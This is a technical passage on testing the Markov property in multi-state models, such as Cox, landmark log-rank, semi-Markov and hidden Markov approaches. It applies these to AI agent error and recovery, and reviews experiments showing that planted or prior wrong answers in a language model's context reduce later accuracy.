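Tests based on transition counts assume constant probabilities, so an error rate that drifts during a run can look like memory. Medical statisticians have developed tests that allow the probabilities to change. They study patients who fall ill, recover and fall ill again, and the risk of each event usually changes over time. They describe these histories with multi-state models, which have a separate rate for each type of transition and can let each rate vary freely over time. One common model has the states "healthy", "ill" and "dead", which correspond to an agent that is on track, in error or beyond recovery.

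When rates can vary from step to step, the Markov property applies to agents at the same step. At step 30, for instance, an agent that has been in error since step 12 must be as likely to recover as one whose error began at step 29.

### Adding history to a proportional-hazards model

The simplest test is a regression for the hazard of one kind of move that includes some part of the agent's history. Titman and Putter (2022), in *General tests of the Markov property in multi-state models*, describe a version that uses the time at which the agent entered its present state. For a move from state $l$ to state $m$ at step $t$, the hazard is

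$$\alpha_{lm}(t; t_l)=\alpha_{lm,0}(t)\,\exp(\theta\, t_l),$$

where $t_l$ is the step of entry into state $l$. The baseline hazard $\alpha_{lm,0}(t)$ can take any shape. This is a Cox proportional-hazards model, so called because history multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every step. If the Markov property holds, $\theta$ is zero.

To estimate $\theta$ for recoveries, the analyst compares the entry step of each agent that recovers with the entry steps of all agents in error at that moment. If the agents that recover tend to have entered later, $\theta$ is positive and fresh errors are easier to fix than old ones. With $\theta = 0.05$, the hazard of recovery at step 30 is $e^{0.05\times17}=2.3$ times as high for an agent whose error began at step 29 as for one in error since step 12. The analyst then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether $\theta$ differs from zero by more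 than chance would explain.

The comparison involves only agents at the same step, so a drift that affects all of them equally cannot cause a false alarm. Cox's model assumes continuous time, but several agents often change state at the same step. For such data, a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each step makes much the same comparison.

To test whether past errors make new ones more likely, the analyst would model the move from "on track" to "in error" and use the number of earlier errors in place of $t_l$. Titman and Putter mention the number of previous visits to a state as a possible choice, though they test only the time of entry. They also warn that the right summary of the past is hard to choose without specific knowledge of the process. The regression can also include the task's difficulty rating and the context length.

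A test can miss strong dependence on the past if it summarizes that past poorly. In one of Titman and Putter's simulations, a patient's chances of changing state depended on the length of the previous spell, which Heckman and Borjas call lagged duration dependence. The test based on time of entry rejected the Markov property in only 8% of samples of 100 patients, compared with the 5% expected if the property held.

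### Comparing runs with different pasts at a landmark step

In a landmark test, the analyst picks a step, called the landmark, divides the agents in the same state at that step into two groups by their past, and follows both groups from there. The test does not require a formula for the effect of history.

Suppose 100 runs are on track at step 20. Of these, 60 have had no errors and 40 have recovered from at least one.

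| History at step 20 | Runs | Err within ten steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never erred | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Recovered from an error | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Both | 100 | 28 | 28% |

If history made no difference, we would expect 16.8 errors in the first row and 11.2 in the second. Pearson's chi-square statistic is 4.76 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.03. The test rejects the Markov property at the 5% level, but the sample is small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38 percentage points.

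The log-rank test makes the same comparison step by step. Say that three agents err at step 21, two of them from the recovered group. That group makes up 40% of the runs, so we would expect 1.2 of the three errors there, and the excess is 0.8. At step 22, 97 agents have not yet erred since the landmark, 38 of them from the recovered group, so the expected share is now 39%. The test adds up the excesses over all later steps:

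$$U=\sum_{t}\left(d_{1t}-d_t\,\frac{n_{1t}}{n_t}\right).$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of agents at risk of an error at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the number that err, while $n_{1t}$ and $d_{1t}$ are the same counts for the recovered group. The analyst divides $U$ by its standard deviation and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. A run that finishes its task at step 26 counts only until then, whereas the simple table requires every run to either err within the next ten steps or last through them.

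Titman and Putter's general version of the test works for any set of states and any transition between them. It groups runs by their state at the landmark, then compares runs from different groups when they are later in the same state. With a landmark at step 10, for example, one group would be the agents in error at that step and the other would be those on track. At each later step, the test takes the agents that are currently on track and compares error rates between the two groups.

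Nobody knows in advance at which step the past matters, so Titman and Putter repeat the test at a grid of landmark steps and combine the results, for instance by taking their average or maximum. The results for neighboring landmarks overlap heavily, so the combined statistic does not follow a standard distribution. The analyst therefore simulates its distribution by multiplying each observed move's contribution to the statistic by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and repeating this with new random numbers. *MarkovTest*, the documentation of Titman and Putter's software, recommends 1,000 repetitions.

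Grouping agents by their state at one step is a rather crude way to test for self-conditioning, because an agent that is on track at step 10 after three mistakes would be in the same group as an agent that has made none. The table above groups agents by whether they have ever erred, which more closely reflects the amount of past error in the context.

But task difficulty alone could produce the table. Suppose agents have a 10% chance of an error in any ten steps on easy tasks and a 50% chance on hard ones, regardless of past errors. If 15 of the 60 agents that never erred and 30 of the 40 that recovered are working on hard tasks, we would expect 12 errors in the first group and 16 in the second, as in the table. This split is plausible because, at these rates, about three-quarters of agents on hard tasks make a mistake by step 20, compared with about a fifth on easy tasks.

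### Measuring the gap between two forecasts

An analyst may care less about whether the Markov property holds exactly than about how much assuming it distorts a forecast. She can measure this by estimating the same probability with and without the assumption.

The Aalen-Johansen estimator is the usual method with the assumption. For each step $u$, the analyst computes a table of transition shares $\hat P_u$ from all the runs, and then multiplies the tables:

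$$\hat P(s,t)=\hat P_{s+1}\,\hat P_{s+2}\cdots\hat P_{t}.$$

*Non-parametric estimation of transition probabilities in non-Markov multi-state models* (Putter and Spitoni, 2018) introduced the landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator, which does not require the Markov assumption. It multiplies estimated transition matrices as the standard Aalen-Johansen estimator does, but uses only the runs that were in the starting state at step $s$. If no run ends early, the estimate is the share of those runs that are in the target state at step $t$.

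Consider 1,000 invented runs, with 800 agents on track at step 20 and 200 in error. At step 21, 40 of the 800 have erred and 100 of the 200 have recovered, which leaves 860 on track and 140 in error. At step 22, 70 of the 860 err and half of the 140 recover. The Aalen-Johansen estimate of the chance that an agent in error at step 20 is in error at step 22 is therefore

$$0.5\times\tfrac{70}{860}+0.5\times0.5=29\%.$$

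Now suppose that 30 of the 70 new errors came from the 100 agents that had just recovered. Of the original 200 agents, these 30 are in error again and 50 never recovered, so the landmark estimate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The Markov forecast is 11 percentage points too low because it applies the average error rate to agents that have just recovered.

Yet for all 1,000 runs together, the Markov calculation gives exactly the right answer, 14% in error at step 22. This is expected, because Datta and Satten proved that the Aalen-Johansen estimator gives valid estimates of the overall share in each state even when the Markov property fails, a result Putter and Spitoni rely on. So if the transition table can change at every step, a match between the predicted and observed share of agents in error, or of runs that have succeeded, is not evidence for the Markov property. Violating the property affects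 only forecasts for agents whose state is known partway through the run.

Soutinho and Meira-Machado (2023) turn this gap into a test in *markovMSM*, a paper on a software package. They add up the difference between the two estimates over the period after the landmark, which gives the area between the two curves. To see how much this area could vary by chance, they resample the original records with replacement and recompute the area for each sample. The test rejects the Markov property if the original area is large relative to the standard deviation across these samples.

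They applied all three tests to records of 929 patients who had surgery for colon cancer. The cancer returned in 468 of them, of whom 414 died. If the Markov property holds, the risk of death for a patient whose cancer has returned does not depend on when it returned. The Cox test did not reject this (p = 0.154). The log-rank test with a landmark at 180 days narrowly rejected it (p = 0.047), and the area test, which combined five landmarks, rejected it clearly (p = 0.006).

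The Cox test may have missed a real effect, because it assumes that each extra day before the cancer's return changes the log hazard by the same amount. But the area test may reject too often. Soutinho, Meira-Machado and Oliveira (2019), in *Methods for checking the Markov condition in multi-state survival data*, tried an earlier version on simulated data that satisfied the Markov property. At the 5% level, it wrongly rejected the property in 23% to 31% of samples of 250 patients and 8% to 11% of samples of 500, while the Cox test did so in 5% and 4%. The 2023 version leaves out the latest times, when both estimates are least stable, but an analyst with a few hundred runs should still check its false-alarm rate on simulated runs first.

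### What each test detects

Titman and Putter compared the Cox test and their log-rank test with the Commenges-Andersen test, a test for frailty, which is the medical term for lasting, unrecorded differences between patients. The equivalent for agents is task heterogeneity. Titman and Putter simulated patients who could fall ill, recover and die. The table gives the share of samples of 100 patients in which each test rejected the Markov property at the 5% level. The log-rank test used a weighted average over landmarks.

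| What affects the moves besides state and time | Cox test, time of entry | Landmark log-rank | Commenges-Andersen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Time already spent in the state | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Frailty that speeds up every move | 87% | 58% | over 99% |
| Frailty that speeds up illness and death but slows recovery | 52% | 59% | 24% |
| Length of the previous spell | 8% | 19% | 5% |
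| The state at one particular time | 7% | 54% | 6% |

Titman and Putter chose the strength of each effect, so a high number in one row does not mean that this kind of memory is easier to detect in general. Tests can be compared within a row, and no test is best in every row.

For agents, the row in which frailty slows recovery matters most, because a hard task probably both causes more errors and makes them harder to fix. In that row, no simulated patient's past affected their future, yet the Cox and log-rank tests each rejected the Markov property more than half the time. A simple Markov model's forecasts would be wrong for such data, but the rejection would not show that past errors cause new ones. The Commenges-Andersen test detected this frailty in only 24% of samples when it used all the moves together, and in 70% when Titman and Putter left out recoveries.

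The Commenges-Andersen test would probably not separate frailty from self-conditioning within a run, since in both cases some runs have far more errors than others. Comparing several runs of the same task can separate the two. The runs share the task's difficulty but not a context, so an error in one run cannot influence another. If first errors come early in all the runs of some tasks and late in all the runs of others, the tasks differ in difficulty.

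Titman and Putter's sleep example shows how to look for memory after allowing for frailty. Researchers in Munich recorded the sleep of 70 people every 30 seconds and labeled each recording as awake, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The people moved between these states 4,637 times. The Commenges-Andersen test gave very strong evidence that people differed (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵). Titman and Putter then adjusted for each person's estimated tendency to make each kind of move and repeated the log-rank tests. They still found memory in moves from awake to non-REM sleep. It was strongest late in the night, when having been awake at some point after about six hours affected how easily a person fell asleep again.

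This analysis was possible because each person contributed about 66 moves. Two or three errors in an agent run give little information about that run's error tendency. Adjusting for each run separately could also remove the effect under study, because a run in which past errors caused many new ones would look like a run with a naturally high error rate. Estimating each task's error tendency from other runs would be safer.

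### Semi-Markov models and their clocks

If a test rejects the Markov property because of the time an agent has spent in its present state, a semi-Markov model is the natural replacement. It lets the chance of leaving a state depend on how long the agent has been there:

$$\Pr(X_{t+1}=j\mid X_t=i,\ \text{in state } i \text{ for } d \text{ steps},\ \text{earlier history})=q_{ij}(d).$$

*Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model* (Broomfield, Weibull and Crowther, 2021) distinguishes clock-forward time, counted from the start of observation, from clock-reset time, counted from entry into the current state. If an agent enters an error state at step 60 and is still in it at step 63, the clock-forward time is 63 and the clock-reset time is 3. A model that uses only clock-forward time is still Markov, though not homogeneous, while one that uses clock-reset time is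 semi-Markov.

The choice of clock should depend on the suspected cause. Context grows throughout a run, so clock-forward time is a rough proxy for context length. Clock-reset time suits an agent that keeps repeating a failed command. Broomfield and colleagues also fit models with both clocks, in which the hazard depends on the time since the start, the time of entry into the current state and the time since that entry.

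Suppose that an agent recovers with probability 0.5 at the first step of an error spell, 0.25 at the second and 0.1 at every later step. Half of all spells last more than one step and 37.5% last more than two. From then on, a spell lasts another ten steps on average, so the mean length is

$$1+0.5+0.375\times10=5.25\text{ steps}.$$

A Markov chain with the same mean has a constant recovery chance of $1/5.25=0.19$, and its spells follow a geometric distribution.

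| | Semi-Markov | Geometric, same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of a spell | 5.25 steps | 5.25 steps |
| Spells that last one step | 50% | 19% |
| Expected further steps after two failed ones | 10 | 5.25 |
| Spells that outlast 20 steps | 5.6% | 1.5% |

The two models give the same long-run share of steps in error, because it depends only on the mean lengths of error spells and on-track stretches. If on-track stretches last 20 steps on average, the share is $5.25/25.25=20.8\%$ in both. Their predictions differ for outcomes that depend on long spells. If a run fails whenever an error spell lasts more than 20 steps, a run with ten error spells fails 44% of the time under the semi-Markov model and 14% under the Markov chain.

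Broomfield and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of patients who could fall ill and die but not recover. Models that ignored the extra clocks gave biased estimates of the rates of moving between states, but fairly accurate estimates of the probability of being in each state and the time spent there. A model can therefore forecast the average run well and still mislead someone deciding when to interrupt a stuck agent.

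A mix of easy and hard tasks also makes the pooled chance of recovery fall the longer an error lasts, so a good semi-Markov fit doesn't prove that agents get stuck. If the mix explains the fall, interrupting the agent early would help only if the interruption made the hard errors easier to fix.

### Why the clock misses self-conditioning

A semi-Markov model cannot represent self-conditioning, because its clock resets whenever the agent changes state, but old errors stay in the context. For example, suppose two agents at step 100 have both been on track since step 95, one after its first error and the other after its sixth. The model gives them the same chance of a new error because their clocks match, even though the second agent may have six failed attempts in its context and the first only one.

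The remedy is to add the number of past errors to the state. "On track" is split into "on track after no errors", "on track after one error" and so on, and $a_k$ is the chance of a new error after $k$ errors. This expanded chain satisfies the Markov property if the number of errors is the only part of the past that affects the next step. If the software around the agent deletes old text from the context, the analyst should count only the errors that remain.

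As an illustration, let the error chance per on-track step be 0.02 with no past errors, then 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 after one to four errors. The average number of on-track steps until the fifth error is

$$\frac{1}{0.02}+\frac{1}{0.03}+\frac{1}{0.04}+\frac{1}{0.05}+\frac{1}{0.06}=145.$$

If past errors had no effect and the chance of an error stayed at 0.02 per step, the fifth error would occur at step 250 on average. Self-conditioning therefore has a large effect on a long run, and an analyst who knew only the initial error rate would miss it.

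The time to the *first* error has the same distribution in both cases, because until that error happens, the agent has no mistakes in its context and the hazard is 0.02 at every step. We therefore can't detect self-conditioning from first errors alone, however much data we have or however strong the effect is. This limits what we can learn from benchmarks that stop a run at the first mistake, and from curves fitted to such data, including Weibull fits to success rates.

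No errors come before a first error, so first errors are useful for studying the other causes. If the labels catch every error and the hazard of a first error rises during a run, something other than past errors is responsible, which could be a growing context or harder steps late in the task. A falling hazard may only mean that the runs on hard tasks have already erred and left the sample.

Tracking error counts does not remove the effect of task difficulty. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, with constant error chances of 0.01 and 0.09, the chance of an error at the next step after 20 on-track steps is 2.3% for agents with no errors, 6.2% for those with one and 8.6% for those with two. The analyst therefore has to compare runs with different error counts on the same task.

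### Hidden states

Another alternative, the hidden Markov model, drops the assumption that the log shows the agent's true state. It assumes that the agent moves among a few unobserved states as a Markov chain, and that each state has its own chance of success. The model treats the log's labels as imperfect signs of the true state, so it can account for mislabeled steps that make the counts show memory the agent doesn't have. It can also represent an agent that goes through good and bad periods.

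*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applied such a model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each language model answered a long series of reasoning questions in one conversation and a series of coding problems in another, with all earlier questions and answers still in the context. The researchers fitted versions with different numbers of hidden states to the first 70% of each series and chose among them by comparing how well they predicted the rest. The version with one state treats outcomes as independent once the question's dataset is known.

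A model with one state predicted best for Claude on coding and for GPT-5.2 on reasoning. For the other two series, the researchers chose a model with three states. Claude's three states on reasoning had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and each tended to last for many questions.

The evidence for these extra states is weak. The three-state version gave Claude's remaining reasoning outcomes a probability only 1.24 times as high as the one-state version, and the ratio for GPT-5.2 on coding was 1.31. The researchers also shuffled Claude's reasoning outcomes, which should destroy any memory, and fitted three states again. The uncertainty interval for reliability was about as wide after shuffling (0.228) as before (0.218). Most of the extra width therefore seems to come from fitting three states, whether or not the order of the outcomes matters, although the paper treats wider intervals as a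 sign that models assuming independence are overconfident. The method can detect strong memory, since the hidden-state model predicted clearly better than one that assumed independence on simulated data with strong memory.

Even a clear result would not have shown self-conditioning. In this model, the hidden state affects the outcome, but the outcome does not affect the next hidden state, so a failure cannot cause a bad period. The same is true of Heckman's urn whose contents someone swaps regardless of the draws. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that if the number of past failures changed the dynamics, the model would need transition probabilities that vary during the session. They also caution that their artificial series of benchmark questions are not direct evidence of what accumulated context does in real use. A run of hard questions could also look like a bad period.

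An autoregressive logistic model, one of the alternatives the paper lists, is closer to self-conditioning. In this regression, earlier successes and failures directly change the chance of the next success.

### What the models cost in data

Each alternative needs more data than a two-state Markov chain. The table shows how many probabilities an analyst must estimate in versions like those above.

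| Model | What the next step depends on besides the label | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, constant | Nothing | 2 |
| Markov chain, clock-forward | Step number, up to 100 | 200 |
| Semi-Markov | Steps in the present error (one, two, more) | 4 |
| Error count | Past errors, from none to four | 6 |
| Hidden Markov, three states | An unobserved condition | 9 |

These models need more data than their number of probabilities suggests, because the most interesting cases are rare. In the semi-Markov example, only 56 of 1,000 error spells outlast 20 steps, so any estimate of what happens to badly stuck agents depends on those 56. For the error-count model, an analyst needs about 3,800 on-track steps with no past errors and another 3,800 with exactly one to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.02 to 0.03 after the first error. An agent spends an average of only 33 on-track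 steps between its first and second errors, so this takes about 115 long runs, all on tasks of similar difficulty.

A regression can reduce the amount of data needed by assuming a simple shape for the effect of past errors. If the analyst assumes that each past error adds the same amount to the chance of a new one, she needs only one more parameter than for the constant chain, and all the steps help to estimate it. But she may miss an effect with another shape, such as one that levels off after two errors.

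The landmark estimator makes no assumption about how the past affects later moves, but it discards every run that was not in the chosen state at the landmark. In the example with 1,000 runs, it used 200. *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* (Maltzahn, Aalen and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing the Markov assumption separately for each kind of move and restricting the data only for those that fail. In that example, old and new errors were equally likely to end at step 22, so the analyst would estimate the recovery rate from all 140 agents in error and restrict the data only when estimating the rate of new errors. But in a small sample, a move may pass the test only because there are too few data to detect its dependence on the past, and the hybrid estimate is then biased.

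A thousand runs on 50 tasks contain many errors but cover only 50 levels of difficulty, and more runs on the same tasks would not add any. The results of any of these models that adjusts for task difficulty with a rating or an assumed distribution therefore depend on how well those 50 tasks represent other tasks.

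## Experiments that edit a model's record of its own mistakes

In logs of ordinary runs, the agents with many past errors are mostly the ones on hard tasks, so an analyst has to adjust for difficulty with ratings or repeated runs. An experimenter can avoid this problem by replacing some of the model's earlier answers in a conversation with wrong ones and then asking for the next answer. Because she decides which conversations contain errors, task difficulty can't explain a difference in accuracy.

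### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately simple task. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn it gets one of these words, adds the word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan, because the dictionary stays in the context and each turn supplies the word to add.

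The researchers first ran the task without any editing on seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The same models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers, so the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date.

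One mistake in a running total makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues score each update against the model's own previous total. This way, each mistake counts only once. Suppose the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64. The correct total is −7, but the model replies −17. If the following word is "alone", worth 46, the correct total is 39, but the model still gets credit for replying 29, since −17 + 46 = 29.

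Accuracy on this measure fell as the runs went on, and either the growing context or the mistakes in it could be the cause. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any decline since turn 1 is due to context length. All versions of the history have the same number of turns, so any further decline in the versions with errors must be due to the errors.

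Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

The task suits this test because the correct reply at turn 100 depends only on the total at turn 99 and the value of the new word, and older answers add no information about either. A coding agent can learn from a failed import, but in this task any influence from turn 40 can only make the model's reply worse.

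The result refutes the simplest model of long runs, in which every step succeeds with the same probability regardless of the past. It is weaker evidence against a Markov chain whose states are "last update right" and "last update wrong". If the planted errors are spread at random, a history with more errors is also more likely to have one at turn 99. Suppose the chance of a mistake were 5% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one, and older turns had no influence. Accuracy at turn 100 would then be 95% with no planted errors, 80% if half the answers were wrong and 65% if all were. A first-order chain would also produce a steady decline. To test whether older errors matter, the experimenter would need to keep turn 99 correct in every version and vary the share of errors only in the turns before it.

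### Larger models and thinking models

Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories, but size did not help with planted errors. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size, and three very large models that answer without thinking first (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507) were nearly perfect. All three still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

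Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing patterns in their context, which helps when the context contains worked examples but hurts when it contains wrong totals. They describe self-conditioning as increasing with model size. Part of that increase may only reflect that larger models are more accurate on a clean history and so have more accuracy to lose.

Thinking models gave a very different result. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about equally accurate whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The paper offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened its tendency to continue the text in front of it. The software also deletes the model's written reasoning after each turn, so earlier work has little influence on how the model handles each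 new word.

The researchers also read some of this reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. This can't be true of the previous total if the usual scoring rule applied. A model that ignored all its earlier answers and added up the whole list again would reach the true total, which would count as a wrong update whenever the previous total was wrong. Presumably the models took the previous total as given and ignored the older ones, as the Markov property requires.

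The experiment could also have missed a small effect. It used 100 runs for each Qwen3 and Gemma3 model, and between 20 and 50 for the very large ones. If planted errors raised a thinking model's chance of a mistake from 1% to 3% per turn, we would expect mistakes at turn 100 in three of 100 runs instead of one, and chance alone often produces such a difference. But the chance of completing 100 turns without a mistake would fall from 37% to 5%.

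### Deleting old turns and checking the total

If old mistakes do harm, deleting them should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this on Gemma3-12B with a sliding window, which keeps only the latest few turns in the context. The model performed better as the window shrank.

Every window contains the most recent turn, so the improvement suggests that older turns matter too. But a smaller window removes correct answers as well as wrong ones, so part of the gain could come from the shorter context. A window also works only if the model won't need anything in the discarded turns, which is true of a running sum but rarely of a software project.

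The researchers also instructed the models at every turn to verify their last total and, if necessary, recompute the sum from the beginning. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning for this test, became more accurate in the early turns, but the checking filled up the context sooner, and their accuracy later collapsed more sharply than without it. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

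Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step does not seem to give it the same protection from past errors that thinking models have. The researchers tested this on Gemma3 by editing the history of earlier turns. If they deleted the reasoning from those turns, the models stopped reasoning altogether. If they kept it and changed only the final answers, the reasoning contradicted the answers. They therefore wrote a program to generate reasoning that matched the planted answers, and accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

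### Failed attempts at the same problem

When an agent's first solution fails, it often tries again with the failed attempt still in its context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects 11 models that reason before they answer. The study used eight sets of problems: four from mathematics competitions, two of general and scientific questions, one on predicting the inputs of programs, and one of arithmetic puzzles. Each model attempted the problems both with nothing else in the prompt and with one or two incorrect solutions, which the prompt called drafts. The instructions told the model to check each draft, state whether it was correct and then write its own solution.

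The drafts were real failed attempts by the three open models that did best on each set, so a tested model might be given its own draft or another model's. The researchers kept only problems that these three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and collected 16 answers per problem from each model they tested.

The paper reports a typical accuracy loss of 10 to 20%. The table shows averages over the four mathematics competitions, including a version with repeated warnings in the prompt that the draft was incorrect and that the model should not copy its answer.

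| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | One wrong draft, labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | not reported |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 19% |

The two strongest models lost only two or three points, and such small drops are uncertain with 60 problems in total. The researchers didn't test proprietary models on the other problem sets because of the cost. Several of the open models lost even more on those sets. On the puzzles, for instance, Qwen3-32B fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and to 25% with two.

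Labelling the draft as wrong recovered more than half of the loss for Nemotron-32B and about half for Qwen3-32B. It did almost nothing for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with the label than without it. Failure to notice that the draft is wrong therefore does not fully explain the drop. On one set of general multiple-choice questions, most models did better with a labelled draft than with no draft, probably because the label rules out one of the four options. Ruling out one number hardly narrows the possible answers to a competition problem.

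Cheng and colleagues also looked at the cases in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. In these cases, the Nemotron models mostly matched or exceeded their accuracy without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its accuracy without a draft on most sets. These comparisons make the models look better than they are, because a run in which a model spots the draft's error is more likely to be one in which it would have done well on the problem anyway.

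### Measuring how closely a new attempt follows the old one

The arithmetic puzzles made it possible to measure what the models took from the drafts. In the Game of 24, the player combines four whole numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to get 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of points that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn one tree into the other. For example, two answers that differ only by a plus sign in place of a minus sign have a distance of 1.

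Cheng and colleagues compared each wrong draft with the answers the model gave to the same puzzle with and without seeing the draft. Across the models, answers given after seeing the draft were closer to it. This also held when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and when the researchers removed a sentence that allowed the model to reuse the draft's sound ideas.

Together, the small distance and the drop in accuracy suggest that a failed attempt keeps the model searching near a solution that doesn't work. A small distance alone would not be a problem, since a correct answer may differ from a wrong one by a single sign.

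The damage can build up when a model repeatedly revises its own work. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems and then try to improve its latest answer over several rounds, with that answer in the prompt each time. Accuracy gradually declined. When the same model instead produced independent answers and the researchers took the most common one, accuracy rose with the number of answers.

### Repeating the same wrong answer

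The drafts appear in the prompt as material to review, whereas *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) puts wrong answers into the conversation as the model's own earlier replies. The user asks a question, the assistant answers wrongly, and this exchange repeats up to ten times before the user asks it again. Nobody tells the model that the answer is wrong. In another version, the user suggests the wrong answer.

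The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about geometric shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answers appeared as the model's own and by 39% when the user suggested them. On 50 programming problems that each model had failed on its first try, five wrong replies lowered accuracy by an average of 36%.

Accuracy fell further when the wrong answer was repeated. Three small open models, tested on six sets of multiple-choice questions, lost 10 to 42% of their accuracy after one wrong reply and 24 to 62% after five. All five replies gave the same wrong answer, so we can't infer how five different mistakes would affect a model. The added text could also lower accuracy, though a multiple-choice answer adds very little.

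Most of the damage comes from models copying the planted wrong answer. On a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the researchers picked that answer at random. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of them would match the planted one. Among seven small open models, between 45% and 87% of mistakes matched it after two wrong replies, and between 75% and 99% after ten. Nam and colleagues also found that repeated correct answers narrow the range of a model's replies. At least in this experiment, the models seem to repeat whatever answer is already in the record, and past errors seem to do harm because the models copy them.

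This explanation works better for a model that gets stuck on one question than for one that makes new mistakes on new questions. In the running sum, the correct reply is different at every turn, so copying an old total would almost always be wrong. A non-thinking model that does worse on this task after many errors must be affected in some other way, perhaps by continuing a pattern of careless answers.

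Nam and colleagues tried to remove the effect by planting wrong answers during reinforcement learning. This raised accuracy after wrong replies by an average of 43% across models and tasks, compared with the same training without planted errors. However, the improvement did not reliably carry over to conversations in which the model had to correct its own wrong answers over several attempts. The training taught models to answer as well as they would have without the planted errors, which isn't enough when a model can't solve the problem from a clean start.

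### Why thinking protects against some past errors and not others

Two results on Qwen3 models in thinking mode seem to conflict. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors did not affect the models, while Cheng and colleagues found that the models lost much of their accuracy after a single wrong draft. Since the model family is the same, the difference must come from the tasks or from how the errors appear.

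Deleting earlier reasoning, which Sinha and colleagues suggest as one reason for the protection, can't be enough on its own. Cheng and colleagues also removed the thinking from their drafts, leaving only the written solutions, and performance still dropped. The instruction to check the draft isn't the main cause of that drop. Qwen3-32B's score on the difficult science questions fell from 58% to 23% without the instruction, and was 34% with it.

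The more likely explanation is that a failed solution is relevant to the current problem, unlike an old total. A thinking model working on a new word in the running sum does not need the total from twenty turns ago. A model that returns to a competition problem sees a plausible-looking approach to the same question, and it may reuse part of that approach even after rejecting the final answer.

Difficulty is another possible explanation, because adding one number is easy for a thinking model, while solving a competition problem is hard. Nam and colleagues expected models to be more susceptible on harder questions, but found only a weak correlation between a model's accuracy on a question before and after it saw wrong answers. But they tested small models without a thinking mode, so difficulty could still be the explanation for Qwen3. An experiment could test this by giving thinking models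 a series of different competition problems, with wrong solutions to the earlier problems in the context.

The two designs measure effects on different probabilities in the two-state model of errors and recoveries. An error in a finished part of the task can raise $a$, the chance that an on-track agent makes a new error, while a failed attempt at the current problem can lower $r$, the chance that an agent in error recovers. For the Qwen3 thinking models, the evidence suggests that old errors leave $a$ roughly unchanged in one simple task and that failed attempts lower $r$ on many harder tasks.

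The effect on $r$ can be large. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 78% with no failed attempt in the context to 43% with one and 25% with two. Task heterogeneity can't explain this decline, since the researchers used the same 653 puzzles each time. But a second failed attempt didn't always lower the score further. On one set of competition problems, the same model scored 37% with one failed attempt and 41% with two.

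A semi-Markov model could represent a falling chance of recovery, $r$, but it would wrongly make $r$ depend on how long the agent has been stuck. The chance of recovery depends on how many failed attempts are still in the context, so deleting them should restore it even if the agent has been stuck for fifty steps.

This favours retrying from a clean context, and extra tries don't make up for a bad one. With five tries at each puzzle, Qwen3-32B solved 98% of the puzzles at least once when it saw no draft, 78% when every prompt included one wrong draft, and 52% when every prompt included two.

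A clean start also discards whatever was useful in the failed attempt. Cheng and colleagues tested a compromise in which the model writes a new strategy, then uses it to pick out the sound steps in the draft. This brought Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the difficult science questions back to 58%, the same as with no draft, but accuracy on the program questions reached only 63%, compared with 76% without a draft. Having the model rewrite the draft instead was much less reliable and lowered accuracy on the science questions to 27%.

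The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft incorrect. On one competition, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41%, still short of the 52% it achieved with no draft. On the other three competitions, its accuracy rose by only two to seven percentage points. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

There is less reason to delete old errors before a fresh subtask if the agent runs on a thinking model. The running-sum results suggest that such a model can ignore its old mistakes when the new subtask includes everything it needs. But these results come from one model family on one artificial task. Few subtasks in real work are so self-contained, and a coding agent that misunderstood a function in one file may well rely on the same misunderstanding in the next.

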